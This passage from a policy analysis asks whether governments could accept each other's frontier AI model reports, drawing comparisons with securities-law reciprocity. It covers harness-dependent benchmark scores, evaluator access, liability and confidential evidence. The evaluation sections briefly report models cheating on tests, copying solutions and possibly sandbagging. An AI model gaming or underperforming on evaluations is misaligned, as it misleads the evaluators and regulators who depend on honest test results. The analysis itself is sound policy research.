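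Illinois went further, both in the relief it offers and in the conditions it sets. Under the version of SB 315 that the Illinois General Assembly published before final passage, a developer that meets a designated federal standard complies with "this Act", not just with its section on incidents. But the federal standard must also address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed act, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, confirms that the act kept the audit condition and that neither California nor New York has one. But it describes the relief as covering only the "corresponding requirements".

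The state agency in Illinois "shall" designate one or more federal rules, while California's office "may" do so. The Illinois duty is an odd one to impose before any federal rule meets the conditions. These clauses have probably not been used yet, since the New York and Illinois acts don't apply until January 2027 and Congress has not passed an incident-reporting law for frontier developers that California could designate.

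None of the three clauses lets a state designate the EU Code or another state's law. Developers can still reuse much of their work within the United States because the three laws share a template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes that template as effectively a national standard.

### A bill that would accept the EU's rules

A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, comes much closer to cross-border recognition. As introduced, it would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in certain kinds of disaster. A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a transparency report.

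The bill gives a developer with a substantially similar safety protocol another way to meet the publication conditions. The developer could agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements the EU adopted under the AI Act's Article 56, which provides for codes of practice, or it could let a federal agency test its models and publish information about the tests. The bill would also accept compliance with another state's substantially similar framework.

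The Illinois bill's terms are much more generous than those the SEC gave Canada. A Canadian company has to file its home prospectus, and American investors can still sue over errors in it. Under the Illinois bill, a developer would apparently only have to agree to the European rules, not show that it had followed them, and in return it would gain a defence against some of the largest claims it could face. A better version would require proof that the developer had delivered its complete Model Report and would remove the defence if the developer knew the report was false.

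### Work that could lead to a common report

The closest existing text to a shared template is the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the EU Code but also on SB 53 and common elements of companies' safety policies. It covers what model reports contain and how they are updated, as well as the developer's general procedures. A developer could adapt it for both the EU and California, but no regulator has to accept the result.

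The OECD has run a voluntary reporting scheme since 2025, in which developers all answer the same questions about how they follow the G7 code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD publishes their answers. The questions cover a company's general practices, so the answers are closer to a framework than to a report on one model.

Regulators could also introduce a common text through a standards body. In California, a developer's framework must explain how the developer incorporates international standards. Under the Code, developers may be able to rely on such standards where they cover the Code's provisions. An international standard for model reports could therefore influence documents in both places before either legislature amended its law. For risk assessment, the Code already calls for developers to consider information from bodies such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes,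 a group of government testing bodies, if the AI Office has endorsed them for that purpose.

According to the European Commission, the companies that signed the Code have a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. The taskforce would be a sensible place to agree on a public summary that also contains California's eleven items.

American lawmakers are also considering who should check the reports. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license independent organisations to audit large frontier developers. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. If Congress passed such a law with incident-reporting rules as strict as the states', Illinois might be able to designate it. Licensed auditors might also make it easier to accept a foreign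 report, since a host could ask one to compare the public version with the confidential original.

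## Where does the comparison with securities law fail?

The three filings sketched for the French developer copy methods that securities regulators used in more favourable conditions. Companies prepared their accounts under detailed rules, licensed auditors checked them, and investors could sue over false statements. Model reports have much less of this protection. They also cover dangers to people who bought nothing from the developer, and some of the evidence in them is unsafe to publish.

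### Test results depend on the set-up

A host country can rely on a foreign document only if it understands the figures in it. Two competent accountants who apply the same policies to a mining company's records should arrive at nearly the same profit. Developers have no comparable rulebook for testing models, and a model's score can change a great deal even if the model stays the same.

Much of the variation comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what information it receives, which tools it can use and when it stops. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores with two harnesses on a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, made up of unfamiliar puzzle games. With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it had selected, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. It scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness that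 also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Second harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

These results are easy to misread. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with an older model's 7.8 per cent, although only the older model had used the standard harness. A regulator reading a foreign report could make the same mistake if the developer gave only the score. OpenAI had already found that the older model's results depended on the set-up, as it explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

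The same problem arises in coding tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares results on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. With one shared harness, six leading models scored between 41.0 and 45.9 per cent. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, rose to 55.4 per cent with a different harness, a gain almost twice the gap between the six models' highest and lowest scores. On another set of coding tasks, GPT-5 scored 46 per cent with one harness and 12 per cent with another.

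Zhang and colleagues were arguing for a position, so they had reason to pick dramatic cases. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) suggests that the effect varies widely between benchmarks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, different harnesses' rankings of models agreed at 0.852 on one benchmark but at only 0.151 on another. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.577.

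Chance can also change a model's score. In a small experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a model solved 11 of 15 simulated retail tasks in one run and 13 in a second run with identical settings. Fifteen tasks are far too few for a reliable score, but a developer with an 80 per cent danger threshold would have found the model below it in the first run and above it in the second.

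Models can also cheat on tests, and the evaluator then has to decide how to score the attempts in which they cheated. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

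Even widely used tests can go out of date quickly. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI abandoned a benchmark it had published eighteen months earlier because it was "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models had been trained on test material. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. The rating firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A host that had named either benchmark in an equivalence finding would soon have had to replace it.

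Most of this evidence concerns coding and puzzles, so it doesn't show how unstable tests of dangerous abilities are. But those tests also need a harness, and OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. With better tools, the French developer's model might have scored 60 on its virus test instead of 40 and crossed the danger threshold. A host worried about safety needs the score from the strongest realistic set-up, which may not be the fairest for comparing models.

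Accounting was less settled than this contrast implies. Most listed EU companies had used IFRS for less than three years when the SEC voted to accept it. IFRS and US GAAP still gave very different figures for many companies, and for mining exploration the SEC required only that companies explain their policies. Zhang and colleagues want something similar for AI. Developers would disclose the harness, and anyone comparing models would either use one harness for all of them or vary it deliberately and report the effect. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels.

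Disclosure would stop a host from comparing unlike scores, but it can't do everything a reconciliation does. An accountant can work out a US GAAP profit from the records behind an IFRS one, but finding out what a model would have scored with a different harness requires running the test again, with access to the model.

### Few outsiders can check the report

A company's auditor belongs to a licensed profession, has a legal role and can ask for the company's records. Outside evaluators of AI models mostly have none of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a proper audit as rigorous checking by a third party with deep access to non-public information, and concludes that no such audits yet existed as of December 2025. Most evaluators could use a model only as ordinary customers could. Their contracts with developers were confidential, and they usually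 examined a model once, although the developer kept changing it.

The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate models, which gives them an interest in more auditing but no obvious reason to understate the quality of existing work.

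Access has improved since then. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it published. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers supply the access and computing credits it needs. Taking no payment protects METR from one kind of pressure, but a developer can still end the arrangement by not inviting it back, whereas a listed company can't avoid an audit by declining to reappoint its auditor.

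Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information.

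Money is a problem even for evaluators that do accept fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that a small firm may come to depend on one developer's contracts, and compares this with the consulting fees that Enron paid its auditor. Testing can also be expensive. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws to test responsibly whether a model could exploit them. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

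Good access also can't make up for a weak test. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An auditor might confirm that the model scored 40 on the virus test and still not know how it would behave in a criminal's hands.

One defence of relying on such checks is that securities regulators never had perfect auditors either. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both had audited accounts. The SEC began accepting Canadian prospectuses eleven years before Congress created a public regulator for auditors. Some similar institutions are now appearing in AI. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard* describes a 2025 standard for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems,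 though such a certificate wouldn't establish that a virus test was sound. Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028. Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to supervise them, modelled on the American regulator of company auditors.

Still, in 1991 the SEC could rely on a large, established auditing profession in Canada. A host accepting a model report today would depend on a few organisations, or on the AI Office's own staff.

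### Victims may have no claim over a false report

The SEC could stop reviewing most Canadian prospectuses partly because investors could sue if one was false. Private lawsuits are a weaker check on model reports, because the states leave enforcement mainly to their attorneys general. If a model contributed to someone's injury, that person might still sue for negligence or product liability and use a false report as evidence, but would have to prove much more than that the report was false.

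Suppose a criminal uses a model to make a virus and a hospital patient catches it. A new right to sue over the developer's report might not help her much. An investor can point to a share price that reflected a company's false statement, but the patient never read the report or bought anything at a price it affected. Her lawyers would have to show that an honest report would have led the developer, a regulator or somebody else to do something that would have prevented her illness.

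The contrast is sharper now that a frontier developer, Anthropic, has sold shares to the public. They began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned in its filing that it could be sued over harm caused by its models. If a listed developer hid a danger in a model report and its shares fell when the truth came out, shareholders who bought in the United States might have a claim under section 10(b), but the patient would not.

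Shareholder lawsuits would give listed developers another reason to report accurately. Those developers may soon include OpenAI, which is reportedly considering a listing in 2027. But these lawsuits would cover only errors that affect the share price, and would compensate only investors.

This weakness has little to do with which country's form the developer used, because the patient has no better claim over a false report written for California. It matters most where a host would give up its own review by accepting a foreign report. California has no pre-release review to give up, and its attorney general could still seek penalties over a European report. In the EU, the AI Office receives a full report and can ask questions about it. If the EU accepted an American report instead, it would lose that check and could not count on private lawsuits to replace it. The Commission could still impose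 fines, which are much larger than the states' penalties.

### The people at risk did not choose it

An investor who buys foreign shares can read a warning that the company wrote its prospectus under foreign rules. She can then pay less or refuse to buy, and she can't lose more than she paid. Anthropic has told its investors in a filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that the company also warned it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release. Investors can weigh these risks against the expected profits, but a hospital patient harmed by a model has no such choice.

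The SEC was stricter where people had less choice, so it applied its size test to Canadian bidders offering their own shares in a takeover but not to rights offerings. By the same reasoning, a government could fairly demand more before relying on a foreign document about a danger to the general public.

A host government also answers to its own residents, and the home regulator may not answer to them. The AI Office might accept a remaining risk that Californians would reject, or reject one they would accept. Some risks also differ by place. A developer might test its safeguards thoroughly in French and English but hardly at all in Spanish, a gap that would matter more in Los Angeles than in Paris.

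Many of the worst dangers are the same everywhere, though. A virus test run well in France is just as informative in California, and a second report on the same test would protect nobody. Refusing the foreign report wouldn't keep the danger out either, because a criminal in a third country could use the model against a California hospital.

An AI model might cause harm before anyone has to report on it. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Axios. He and some other evaluators want outside testing during training. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic also warns in its filing that AI could advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, now that its models contribute to its own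 research.

If Hobbhahn is right, a host gains less than it might expect by requiring its own disclosure form at release, and it might gain more by cooperating with a home regulator that can examine the model earlier. The danger to bystanders is a strong reason for a host to keep the power to ask for more evidence or stop a release, but a much weaker reason to make the developer write up the same evidence twice.

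### Useful evidence may be unsafe to publish

When Ontario cleared a prospectus, the SEC and every investor could read the same document, so analysts could find mistakes that both regulators had missed. A public model report gives outsiders much less to check. Brundage and colleagues note that developers withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because those details could help an attacker.

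They expect confidential evidence to become more important. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards. Publishing how the safeguards work could help people break them. As models become more complex, a model's answers may reveal less about how it produced them, and some models may deliberately do badly in tests.

A host therefore has to trust the home regulator's reading of the confidential evidence or ask to see it. If California, New York and Illinois each took a copy of the full European report, it could be stolen from three more places. The SEC never faced this problem with Canadian prospectuses, which companies wrote for publication.

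Companies do share secrets safely in other settings. A mining company shows its auditors contracts and internal estimates that investors never see. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditors would publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A host could likewise send an inspector to read the European report instead of asking for a copy.

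This would reduce the risk of a leak, but the public would still depend on a summary it couldn't check. Confidentiality can hide embarrassing findings as well as dangerous ones, especially if the company has a say in what the evaluator publishes. Time also helps less than it does with commercial secrets, because instructions for growing a virus remain dangerous, whereas a mining deal is no longer sensitive once the company announces it.

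### The two sides have little to exchange

Under the MJDS, each country could benefit its own companies by accepting the other's documents. Leading AI developers, however, are concentrated in a few countries, above all the United States. All six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 are American; NPR lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. If the EU accepted American model reports, most of the savings would go to American companies. By contrast, when the EU accepted US GAAP in 2008, European companies had already gained from the SEC's decision to accept IFRS.

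The United States also has no federal regulator with powers like the AI Office's. The nearest equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works with developers on a voluntary basis. The draft Great American AI Act, published in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), would have established the centre in law and given it $300 million over three years. Licensed auditors would have checked large developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

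The two representatives later split the draft into several bills. The part on the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As introduced, it would also have barred states from imposing new duties in these areas.

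On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. The law firm Crowell & Moring finds support for safety rules in both parties but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

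Trahan's revision would affect cross-border acceptance because even if the EU reached an understanding with a federal agency, developers could still have extra duties in California or New York. The original bill might eventually have given the EU one American system to assess.

Ontario's staff reviewed prospectuses, but no US state agency has to read an AI transparency report, so the EU would have no American review to rely on. The lack of a federal AI regulator is a smaller problem, because Canada had no national securities regulator in 1991 either, and its provinces coordinated their rules. California, New York and Illinois already have very similar laws and could do the same.

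Acceptance can be one-sided. The SEC accepted IFRS accounts from foreign companies without a separate agreement with each country. California could accept European model reports in the same way, since they are fuller than the reports its own law requires. The EU has much less reason to accept the shorter American reports.

### Which differences could disappear?

Legislation could deal with some of these differences. Congress could create a federal regulator with the power to demand full reports, and legislatures could raise penalties or give victims a right to sue. The right to sue would help less than the other changes, because victims would still struggle to prove that a false report caused their injury.

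An auditing profession would need legislation and time. A law can require audits by a certain date, but auditors would still need time to gain experience, and the highest levels of assurance depend on unfinished research. In the meantime, a host could rely on outside checks for narrow questions, such as whether the developer ran a test as it described.

Regulators may be able to agree on lasting rules for how to design and report tests of AI models, but the tests themselves will probably need to be replaced often. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may be too easy next year, so evaluators may never have a stable set of tests while models keep improving. Models may also cheat or underperform when people test them, a problem geologists don't face when they drill into a gold deposit. Developers could still start disclosing their test harnesses at once, and evaluators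 could agree on how to treat cheating.

Even with mature tests and excellent auditors, AI models could still endanger bystanders, and some evidence would still need to stay secret. A host country can accept a foreign report despite these problems, but they are reasons for it to keep its own powers to investigate and a secure way to see the confidential evidence. Developers could become less concentrated if strong companies emerge elsewhere, but securities-style reciprocity would need many such companies, and regulators can't create them by agreement.
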